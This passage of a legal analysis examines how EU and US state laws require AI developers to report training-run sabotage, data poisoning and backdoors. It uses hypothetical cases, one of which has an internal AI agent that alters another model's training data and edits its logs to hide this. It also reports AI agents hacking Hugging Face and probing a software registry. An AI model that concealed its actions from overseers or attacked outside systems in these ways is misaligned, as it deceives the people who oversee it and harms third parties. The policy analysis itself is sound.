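Even so, the draft helps in interpreting the reporting duty for models. Both duties depend on the same defined term, and courts normally give a defined term one meaning throughout a law. The Omnibus also sends some high-risk incident reports to the AI Office, mainly where one company makes both the system and the model inside it. The same officials will therefore eventually read both kinds of report, and they are unlikely to want two meanings of "serious harm to property".

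Some other parts of the draft carry over less well because they depend on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The procedural rules don't carry over at all. Under Article 73, for example, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The draft's examples of such alterations include overwriting training data and modifying log files. Article 55 has no such rule, so the developer in Case B can delete the poisoned documents and retrain without telling anyone first.

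### Models that are not yet part of a system

The European Commission notes in its draft that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident "only in relation to AI systems". An AI system is a working whole that takes input and produces output, like a chatbot. The Act treats a model as a component, which becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A half-trained model in a data centre usually isn't part of a system.

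On a strict reading, then, providers would have to report only incidents in systems built on their models. Those systems have an enormous number of users and will sometimes do harm, so lawyers can't dismiss this reading by arguing that it leaves Article 55(1)(c) without effect.

The AI Office, which enforces the duty, reads it more widely. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the office counts as a serious incident any incident or malfunctioning of a *model* that leads to one of the four results. This reading fits the preceding paragraph of Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its use. A developer could dispute the office's reading on the grounds that the legislature mentioned development in that paragraph but not in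 the one on incidents.

None of this matters much in Case D, because the agent there is a finished model connected to tools, which is a system on either reading.

### Harm that has not happened yet

The words "leads to" in Article 3(49) require an actual result. When EU legislators want to cover harm that is only possible, they usually say so, and Article 3(49) has no such wording. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, an incident is significant if it has caused "or is capable of causing" severe disruption to services. A few definitions after Article 3(49), the AI Act defines a "widespread infringement" as one that "has harmed or is likely to harm" people's collective interests.

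Under the European Commission's draft, harm must have occurred, but it is enough that the system probably caused it. A patient's death could therefore count even if nobody is sure of the cause, but a backdoor that might hurt someone next month would not. The draft also mentions that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose framework the Commission tries to follow, calls an event that could have caused harm a "hazard" rather than an incident.

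In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Near misses appear in act legal's list of what a provider must report, but only as patterns that seem connected to a serious incident. Without a serious incident, the provider has no report in which to include a near miss.

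This is a large obstacle in Cases B and C, because neither backdoor has harmed anyone. Even in the hospital variation on Case C, the patient's injury would have to be serious. The draft counts an injury that prolongs a hospital stay, but a bruise would probably be reportable only in California. The disruption of the hospital's software could also count if it was irreversible, since hospitals can be critical infrastructure. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include patient records that nobody can reliably restore.

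### When a person damages the model

Article 3(49) describes an AI system going wrong and harming something else, whereas in sabotage a person damages the model itself. The definition could still cover some sabotage.

The draft describes a malfunction as any function of the system "not performing as intended", with examples such as a significant drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. A corrupted model malfunctions whether the cause was sabotage or a mistake. A model with a backdoor also malfunctions, because it isn't performing as its provider intended.

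The word "incident" may be wider still. The Act doesn't define it, but the draft distinguishes it from a malfunction, based on the phrase "incident or malfunctioning". In NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. An unauthorized change to training data or weights is an obvious example. According to the draft, definitions from other laws don't apply to the AI Act, but they do show that the ordinary meaning of "incident" in EU law includes an attack on a computer system.

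Tampering by a person can count as a serious incident, but only if it leads, through the model, to one of the listed harms. In Case A, the tampering causes none of these harms because the company deletes the model.

The link can be indirect. The draft's test is whether the harm would have happened without the malfunction, and its example is a doctor who chooses the wrong treatment after an AI system misreads a scan. The hospital attack passes this test, but the draft also limits causation to cases where people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A company could argue that it could not foresee the use of a trigger it didn't know about, but that argument seems weak. Article 15 of the Act names data poisoning among the attacks that providers of high-risk systems must guard against, so the legislature evidently foresaw such attacks.

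### A ruined run as harm to the developer's own property

A better argument for reporting Case A is that the malfunction seems to have seriously harmed the company's own property. Article 3(49) does not require the damaged property to belong to somebody else. Frontier models are very expensive, and the malfunction made this one worthless.

The damage from sabotaging a training run is probably serious enough to count. Under the European Commission's draft, damage is serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A developer doesn't buy the model it trains, so the nearest equivalent is the cost of training. In a 100-day run with a constant daily cost, 5% is five days of training. Sabotage that spoils three weeks of the run is well over that threshold, but sabotage that staff catch after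 two days is not, if they have a clean checkpoint to return to.

It is less clear that a model is property in this sense. Unlike SB 53, the Act does not mention intangible property. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights supports counting a model as property, because it protects intellectual property as part of the right to property. The 2024 Product Liability Directive suggests the opposite, because it treats data corruption separately from property damage. The directive is about compensation, so it is only a rough guide to a reporting law, but its exclusion of damage to the defective product itself suggests a more basic difficulty.

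The definition requires a malfunction and a harm that results from it. In Case A these are the same event, because the corruption of the weights is both the malfunction and the loss of the model. The company also wasted electricity and computing time, but those are expenses, not damaged property. If the saboteur's code had overheated and destroyed the processors, the company would have lost property separate from the model, but the code would have caused that loss directly, not through a malfunction of the model.

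The argument would also make far too much reportable. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so an honest bug that ruined a week of that 100-day run would count too. The draft interprets another part of the definition narrowly so that authorities don't receive a stream of reports that require no action, and reports of failed training runs would be a good example. The required contents of a report suggest the same limit. According to act legal, a provider must eventually describe the model's outputs that led to the incident, but a model that the company deletes during training may never have produced an output that affected anything.

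Case A is therefore probably not a serious incident, but the property argument is much stronger in Case D. There the agent malfunctions and damages a different model, so the cause and the harm are separate. Suppose the agent changes the data on day 60 of a 100-day run and an engineer discovers the change on day 80. Repeating those 20 days means redoing 20% of the run, four times the draft's minimum.

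The company could reply that nothing is beyond use, because it has a clean copy of the data and a checkpoint from day 60. That reply is good if the checkpoint exists. The company could also reply that the Act exists to protect other people from AI, not to protect a company from its own tools, but this has no clear basis in the wording of Article 3(49). If the agent had destroyed every checkpoint as well, the company would find it hard to explain why it had no serious incident to report. As under California's harm category, it matters whether an agent or an employee did the damage.

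### An unused backdoor and fundamental rights

Case C could instead qualify under the third item in Article 3(49), which omits the word "serious" and refers to the infringement of an obligation. A company can infringe an obligation before anyone is harmed. For example, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and a company can infringe that duty without any data leaking.

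Suppose the model in Case C runs an assistant that can read users' email, and the trigger makes it forward messages to a stranger. The service then left many people's correspondence exposed for weeks. The backdoor was a malfunction, and it arguably put the company in breach of a duty that protects a fundamental right, even though nobody used the trigger.

Under the European Commission's draft, an unused backdoor probably wouldn't count as a reportable infringement, because it hasn't yet interfered with anyone's rights. The draft treats infringements as reportable only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. In both examples, the system has already treated people unlawfully.

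A critic could call the draft's reasoning circular. It reads the item narrowly because only serious incidents are reportable, but Article 3(49) itself defines which incidents are serious. The more practical reason, that authorities can't usefully handle every minor infringement, is sounder and applies equally to models.

Causation is also a problem for the argument. The company may have broken the GDPR by letting one employee add fine-tuning data without review, but then the infringement led to the malfunction, not the reverse. There may also have been no infringement. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that an organization's security was inadequate.

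The provider would have to report Case C in the EU if the insider had chosen surnames common in one ethnic minority as the trigger and the model had then ranked those applicants lower. Recruiters would have set off the backdoor without knowing it existed, causing large-scale discrimination, which is reportable even if nobody is injured. In California and New York, the case would not meet the injury condition.

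### Reports and requests so far

Providers and officials already disagree about how far the duty extends. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI filed although the Act may not have required one. In another case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

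The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has caused the most argument. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. After finding the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, the AI Office asked OpenAI for information about the hack and Anthropic for information about a model that gained access to three outside organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. All of them involved outside organizations or became public, so they are little guide to how the Act treats tampering that a company discovers and keeps to itself.

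If a provider wrongly decides that it doesn't have to report an incident, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with the $1 million that California can seek for a violation.

In the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Office also takes the view that Article 55(1)(c) covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and theft of the weights. Its reason is that such breaches may affect the provider's duties on systemic risk and cybersecurity. On this reading, such a breach is covered even if it causes none of the four harms.

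A provider could object that the list in Article 3(49) is exhaustive and does not include security breaches. That objection works only if the definition applies to models. If it applies only to systems, the Act does not define "serious incident" for models, and the AI Office has more freedom to interpret the term. A developer that relies on the word "system" to argue that an unfinished model falls outside the definition would therefore weaken its best argument against having to report a security breach.

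## EU Code of Practice: cybersecurity breaches and the five-day report

The Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not on the AI Act's list of harms. Tampering with a training run is arguably such a breach even if nobody gets hurt, so the Code might require a report where the Act's definition doesn't.

### Commitment 9, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers incidents in Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter. A company that signs the chapter agrees to track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before the model reaches the market.

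The company first has to find out that an incident has happened. Signatories agree to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report an incident. They also agree to consider the chapter's suggested methods for monitoring a model after release. These are mostly ways of learning what a released model has done to other people. The chapter suggests reviewing training data "for indications of data poisoning or tampering" only as one possible method of risk analysis, under a different commitment. A signatory could therefore follow every search step in Commitment 9 without looking at its own training logs.

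A full report has nine items, and the first seven go into an initial report:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the available material on the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

The other two items can come later: an analysis of the root cause, including the model outputs that led to the incident, and any related patterns the company noticed while monitoring the model. A company that doesn't yet know something says so in the report. The Commission's reporting template follows the same list, according to Digital Policy Alert. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

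The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Initial report due within | On the Act's list of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

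The five days run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The duty applies even if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm. These are presumably calendar days, since the chapter specifies "business days" for other deadlines. The chapter allows an exception for "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't explain what they are.

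More than one deadline can apply to the same event. In the hospital variation on Case C, the company probably had enough information to suspect a connection on 20 June, when it heard about the injured patient. If the patient's injury was serious, the report was due by 5 July. If the attack also did irreversible damage to the running of the hospital, the report was due by 22 June.

After the initial report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which means repairing the harm where possible and dealing with the related risks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. Suppose the five-day deadline applies to the original Case C, and the company finds the poisoned examples on 1 March. The initial report is due by 6 March and the first update by 3 April. If the company resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due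 by 19 June. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

### A breach in which nothing leaves the company

The five-day deadline applies to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The chapter doesn't define that term, but according to its glossary, "including" introduces examples, not a complete list. An event can therefore qualify even if nobody steals anything. EU law uses "breach" this way elsewhere. Under the GDPR, for example, a security breach that leads to the unlawful alteration of personal data is a personal data breach, even if the attacker takes no copy.

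In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues also define exfiltration unusually broadly, as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". An intruder who opens a checkpoint and changes it has accessed the weights, so this may count as exfiltration even if the intruder doesn't transfer the file. "Associated assets" might include training code or data, but the glossary doesn't explain the term.

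This definition doesn't fit a trusted insider well, because it requires the actor to be unauthorized. In California's definition, "unauthorized" describes the access or modification, so an employee with valid credentials can still make an unauthorized change. The engineer in Case A is authorized but does something forbidden, so they would probably not be an "unauthorised actor" unless the files were in storage they weren't allowed to access.

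The word "cyberattacks" is a better basis for including insiders. The chapter doesn't define this word either, but a 2019 EU regulation on sanctions for cyberattacks counts altering data on an information system without the owner's permission, which describes Case A well. The chapter's glossary entry for "insider threats", a term from the security rules, also lists "disgruntled employees" and covers AI models with access to sensitive resources. The drafters evidently saw insider sabotage as a security problem.

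Data poisoning by an outsider is probably a cyberattack in the Code's sense, but it is hard to call it a breach when the attacker didn't have to get past any security. Recital 76 of the AI Act gives data poisoning as an example of a cyberattack on an AI system. Under the sanctions regulation, it probably isn't a cyberattack, because the attacker never alters anything on the developer's systems. The recital is about high-risk systems, but it is a better guide to the Code's vocabulary than a regulation on sanctions.

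The deadlines also apply only if the model's involvement "led to" the breach. This is easy to apply to the hack of Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were the attackers, but harder to apply to sabotage, where the model is the target. However, the glossary's definition of exfiltration includes theft by a human intruder, and a stolen model is also only a target. If being the target didn't count as involvement, the deadline would not cover ordinary theft, which the drafters clearly meant to include. Being the target should therefore count as involvement in tampering too.

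The chapter sets no threshold for "serious", but its recitals suggest measuring seriousness by systemic risk rather than financial cost. Under the recitals, every commitment should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and reporting should remain proportionate to that risk. By that measure, a ruined run that cost $50 million could be less serious than a few hundred poisoned examples that cost nothing to add, if those examples put a dangerous backdoor into a widely used model.

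### Whether the Code widens the duty to report

On a narrow reading of the Code, the five-day item only sets a deadline for breaches that meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires a harm on the Act's list. On a wide reading, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if it causes none of those harms. The meaning of "serious cybersecurity breach" matters much less on the narrow reading.

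The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret a neighbouring commitment in the same chapter. It looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, then at the surrounding text and related law, and then at the purpose. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a provision should have some practical effect. These methods don't all give the same answer when applied to the five-day item.

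The best argument for the narrow reading comes from the surrounding text. Under the glossary, the Act's definition of a term applies wherever the chapter uses that term, and "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation. Commitment 9 is about "serious incidents" throughout, and the Act defines that term. The required contents of the report also fit this reading, because the company must describe "the resulting harm" and the victim, and a backdoor that nobody used has caused no harm and has no victim.

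Under the narrow reading, the five-day item would still speed up some reports. In the variation on Case C where the trigger caused large-scale discrimination, the company would normally have 15 days to report, but it would have only five because the infringement came from a serious breach.

Requiring a report only after harm has occurred would do very little about stolen weights, the first example in the text. Someone who steals a model usually takes a copy, so the developer still has its property, and any harm to other people may come months later or go unnoticed. The five days would therefore often start long after the theft. The deadline is also shorter than the one for a death, which makes more sense if its purpose is to let the authorities act before anyone misuses the model.

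The ordinary meaning of the words also favors the wide reading. The four items share the same structure, and each names a result of the model's involvement. Three of them repeat the harms in Article 3(49) almost word for word, and their deadlines match those Article 73 sets for high-risk systems. The five-day item has no counterpart in either article, so the drafters must have added it on purpose. They listed it as a separate result rather than as a rule for speeding up the others.

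A recital adds some support. Samwald and colleagues call for interpreting the chapter according to its purpose, "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". Serious cybersecurity breaches are reportable under the Commission's guidelines, which were published in the same month as the Code. The recital and the glossary therefore support different readings, unless the Act's definition covers AI systems but not models.

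The wide reading seems better overall. It explains why the drafters included theft, and the AI Office, which receives the reports, shares it. But the glossary is a real obstacle, and a court might give it more weight than the AI Office does. A signatory could also argue that a voluntary code can't add to a duty that the legislature has defined. That is right about the law, but companies can promise more than the law requires, and signing the Code may be such a promise.

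OpenAI's conduct suggests that it may prefer a narrow reading, according to Euractiv. The company reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, but it did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. It also did not report the RubyGems episode, in which independent researchers say its agents targeted a software registry and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI says that the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws, so the disagreement may be more about the facts than the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there have been and where they affected the EU, so it apparently doesn't assume that the formal reports cover them all.

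### Near misses

The chapter defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". This definition seems to fit a backdoor that a company finds before anyone uses it.

Signatories must take near misses into account when they identify a model's risks. A near miss can also be a reason to reassess their safety framework or update the model report they send to the AI Office. But they do not have to file an incident report about a near miss. Under Commitment 9, near misses belong only in the later reports on an actual serious incident.

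The section on identifying risks complicates this slightly, because it refers to information about "serious incidents and near misses (pursuant to Commitment 9)", as if Commitment 9 required signatories to collect information about both. At most, this means that signatories should record their near misses.

Whether the company has to report Case C as a serious incident therefore depends on the reading. On the narrow reading, the unused backdoor is a near miss, which the company has to consider but doesn't have to report as an incident. On the wide reading, the breach itself is the serious incident, even though no harm followed, and it happened when the insider planted the backdoor.

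### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the others are small companies for which that chapter has little relevance, because it covers only models with systemic risk. Providers that don't develop such models can choose whether to sign the chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

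Meta declined to sign the Code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list of signatories either. A provider that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents without undue delay and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies, but it hasn't promised to report anything within five days. In practice, the AI Office could easily use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark and ask a non-signatory that took three weeks to report a stolen model to explain the delay.

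According to the chapter, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a signatory complies with the Act. Breaking a commitment isn't automatically an offence either. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, so to fine one for missing a five-day report, it would have to show that the company had also failed to report under Article 55. The Act requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

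If the Code widens the reporting duty only for companies that sign it, OpenAI, which signed, would have to report tampering that Meta, which did not, could keep to itself. A company worried about reporting would also have a reason not to sign. The AI Office's view avoids this odd result because serious breaches would fall under the Act's own duty, which applies whether or not a company signs the Code.

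### The four cases under the five-day deadline

On the narrow reading, the five-day deadline adds nothing in Cases A, B and C, because they involve no harm on the Act's list. In Case D, it would matter only if damage to the developer's own model counted as serious harm to property. The rest of this analysis assumes the wide reading is right and the developer has signed the chapter.

Cases A and B also involve unfinished models. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued that the Act's exemption for research and development covers testing, and the argument is at least as strong for a training run that the developer abandons. But the chapter extends Commitment 9 to the whole lifecycle and cites as part of its basis recital 115 of the Act, which refers to serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use.

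If the Act covers the model, Case A is a cyberattack by an insider, but it may not be a serious one, because the company deleted the ruined model and it poses no further risk. The better argument for reporting, as under New York's June bill, is that the employee could have planted something worse. Suppose an engineer finds unexplained changes under the employee's account on 2 April, and the employee admits to the sabotage on 9 April. The report would be due on 7 April if those changes already made sabotage reasonably likely, and otherwise on 14 April. The five days would not include the earlier weeks, when everyone was looking for a bug.

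Of the four cases, Case B has the weakest grounds for a report. The outsider attacked the model but did not break into anything, and the testers caught the backdoor before it could endanger the public. Treating every such discovery as a serious breach would also discourage companies from looking for backdoors. A company still has one good reason to report voluntarily, because the poisoned pages may remain online, where other developers' crawlers can collect them. The initial report has a place to recommend that the authorities warn other companies.

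Case C is probably reportable if the backdoor could do real damage, because the compromised model reached very many users. The company would have to report by 6 March, even though it would have nothing to report in California or New York at that point. If the trigger only made the model write gibberish, the breach might not be serious enough to report.

Case D fits the wording best because one of the company's own models carried out the attack, which counts as "involvement" without stretching the word. The glossary's description of insider threats also explicitly includes AI models. The company could object that the agent was careless rather than hostile, but the edited logs make that hard to believe. The company doesn't have to show that the agent used "deceptive techniques" or that the incident reveals a higher catastrophic risk. On the earlier timeline, the EU report would be due on 6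 April if the altered logs alone gave the company good reason to suspect a serious breach. At the latest, it would be due by 25 April, five days after the team became confident that the agent was hiding its actions. New York's deadline falls between 23 April and 15 May, and California's is probably 27 May.

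## Duties that apply when no incident report is due

A developer that decides it has no incident to report still has other duties under the same laws. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, describe each new model at release, send regulators summaries of some risks, and avoid misleading people about those risks. None of these duties depends on an injury, so they can apply to tampering that the incident definitions leave out. But they mostly require a company to tell a regulator about its plans and general view of the risk, and in California and New York it can often comply without mentioning that anybody tampered with a model.

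### Promises about unreleased weights

California and New York both require a large developer's framework to cover how the developer protects unreleasedweights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". California's SB 53, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" this protection. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" this protection. "Unreleased" probably includes the weights of a model that customers can use over the internet but cannot download.

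Neither act sets a minimum level of security. The requirement has force mainly because large developers must also comply with what they publish, and a company that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report an incident.

A successful attack doesn't prove that the company broke its framework. Suppose the company in Case C, where an insider poisons the fine-tuning data, has promised that two people will approve every change to that data. If the insider acted alone, the company broke that promise. If the framework promises only to manage access carefully, the Attorney General would find it much harder to prove a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguely, although New York's requirement for detail may limit this.

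The requirement also covers only weights. Poisoned data and sabotaged code therefore count only if they "modify" the weights, and whether they do is as uncertain here as in the definition of a critical safety incident. The public may not see the details, because developers can redact their frameworks to protect their cybersecurity. Developers must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the removed information for five years.

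Neither act requires a company to report that it has broken its own framework, so the Attorney General has to find out some other way. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could compare published commitments with a public release, but nobody outside the company could make that comparison for a training run that an employee had secretly corrupted.

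A company that tightens its controls after an attack may reveal slightly more. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it could probably justify a new rule about reviewing training data as good practice, without mentioning the attack that prompted it.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. New York imposes the same duty, but developers can follow a different schedule only if the state's office agrees to it.

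This duty matters most in Case D, where the company's own AI agent changes the training data and edits its logs. To decide whether it has a critical safety incident, the company must consider whether the agent's conduct demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. That analysis is an assessment of risk from internal use. If the company concludes that the risk has not increased enough to require an incident report, it still seems to owe the state a summary of how it reached that conclusion. If the summaries follow calendar quarters, an incident discovered on 1 April would belong in the summary for April to June.

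The summary might not be very informative, because neither act specifies what it must contain. A company could write that it had reviewed the behaviour of its internal agents and found no material increase in risk. It could also skip a formal assessment of the incident, though that would be risky. Its framework must describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, and an agent that edits its own logs is an obvious example.

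Cases A and B probably fall outside this duty, because a person did the tampering and the company was not yet using the damaged model. Case C may fall within it, because developers commonly use their released models for their own work, and a backdoored model that writes code inside the company is a risk from internal use. Anyone who knew the trigger might be able to steer the model by putting the trigger in a document it was likely to read.

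These summaries are confidential. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may see them, and they are exempt from public-records requests. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to risk reports under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422.

### Release reports and misleading statements

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. For smaller developers, the report mostly covers basic information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their frameworks.

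Transparency reports have no required item for tampering during development. In Case B, the company's report will describe the clean model it trained after finding the backdoor, and it can leave out the poisoned one.

In Case C, the company published its report before it knew about the backdoor. Neither act requires it to correct the report after finding out. It must publish a new report only if it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of the old one, and its own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. A version retrained without the poisoned examples might not count as substantially modified, since it could behave identically for almost every user.

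Even when no incident report is due, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they comply with their frameworks. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which should protect the original report in Case C if the company's tests were sound.

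That exception would not cover the same claim if the company repeated it after finding the poisoned examples. The company also could not safely blame the model's withdrawal on poor performance if the backdoor gave people expert help with a biological weapon. But it could withdraw the model without giving a reason, because the ban does not create a general duty to speak. In Case A, where an employee ruins a training run, even a false explanation might be lawful under these acts, because a company that blamed a delayed product on "technical problems" would not be making a statement about catastrophic risk.

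### Employees who report tampering

An employee who knows about tampering may be able to tell the authorities even when the company has no duty to. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this now includes violations of SB 53, such as breaking a framework or failing to report an incident. The law can protect an employee who makes a reasonable mistake, which helps because the incident definitions are unclear. An engineer in Case D who reasonably thought the company had failed to report an incident could be protected even if a court later decided that no report was due.

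SB 53 also protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. The term includes only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

It isn't clear which employees the whistleblower rules cover. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a court could limit them to safety team members who work on catastrophic risks, or extend them to anyone with some responsibility for information security. Their wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also counts lost property, supports the broad reading. Sabotage of a training run can destroy very valuable property, so the people who guard training runs should qualify.

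This wider definition protects more people, but it does not add ruined models to the dangers they can report. In Case A, a security engineer may be a covered employee, but the deleted model endangers nobody, so the engineer would need to identify a violation of the law. In Case C, a covered employee could report the backdoor to the Attorney General if managers refused to withdraw the model and the trigger could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. The institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough.

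SB 53 protects reports of a danger that results from a catastrophic risk. Because a risk can exist before anything has gone wrong, the law seems to protect some reports made before harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press takes a narrower view in its comparison of whistleblower laws, which lists SB 53 as giving no such protection. The newspaper makes a stronger point about contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Early drafts covered them, but the final text does not. This matters for data poisoning because workers at the outside firms that supply fine-tuning data may be the first to notice something odd.

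SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Developers must update the person who raised a concern every month, and share the concerns and the company's responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. The law also protects employees who report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it does not explicitly protect those who go to the press. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue.

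New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the state relies on an existing law that protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law has no 50-death threshold and also covers contractors, so it would probably protect more of the people who discover tampering. Workers normally have to try to tell their employer before going to a public authority.

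### Cybersecurity under the EU Act and the Code

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act is stricter than the American framework duties. It requires providers to have adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whereas the two states mainly require companies to describe the security they have chosen. The Article applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code of Practice, and a provider can violate it without causing harm. As under EU data protection law, however, a successful attack alone probably would not prove that the security was inadequate.

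The Code chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires each signatory to name the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Measures against insiders include training staff to recognize insider threats and running background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights. Signatories must also run models in isolated environments so that the models cannot copy themselves elsewhere. The chapter explicitly refers to sabotage by models, which happens in Case D.

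The chapter lists "checking training data for indications of tampering" as its one measure for reducing "the risk of sabotage to model training and use". A signatory that does not check its data must achieve the same objective some other way. This requirement is much firmer than the chapter's advice on risk analysis, which only suggests reviewing training data. The company in Case C should therefore have had some safeguard that could catch poisoned examples before release.

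Checking the data would not reveal the altered code and settings in Case A. Some of the chapter's general measures could help, such as monitoring devices for suspicious activity and limiting access to weights, but the chapter lists no equivalent check for training code.

The Code also exempts a model from all its security measures while the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The chapter's glossary treats each version of a model separately for this comparison, so a signatory could argue that a half-trained model is its own version and is exempt until it overtakes the best downloadable model. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It makes much less sense for sabotage, since a backdoor planted early in training may still be there when the model becomes one of the most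 capable in the world. A signatory could instead secure the whole run from the start, and the chapter's general promise of protection "along the entire model lifecycle" favors doing so.

### When the EU model report must change

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report describes the training data, the tests, the company's security measures and any available reports from outside security reviewers. It also lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

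The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Samwald and colleagues give several examples, including a near miss that involves the model or a similar one. The update must include a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed. The signatory should complete the update within a reasonable time, though the chapter sets no exact deadline, and must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

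This duty is the most likely of those that apply without a reportable incident to inform a regulator of a particular case of tampering, because a company can hardly explain why its old justification failed without mentioning the backdoor. Signatories must also reassess their safety framework if they have reason to think they have not followed it, and the assessment must list the instances where they did not. They send the AI Office any resulting update to the framework, but the chapter does not expressly require them to send the assessment itself.

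The update rule has less effect on unreleased models, which may not have a model report yet. In Case B, the company can complete its first report after it has removed the backdoor. It must consider relevant near misses when it identifies the new model's risks, so the poisoning might appear in that report, but probably in much less detail.

### What the companies promise

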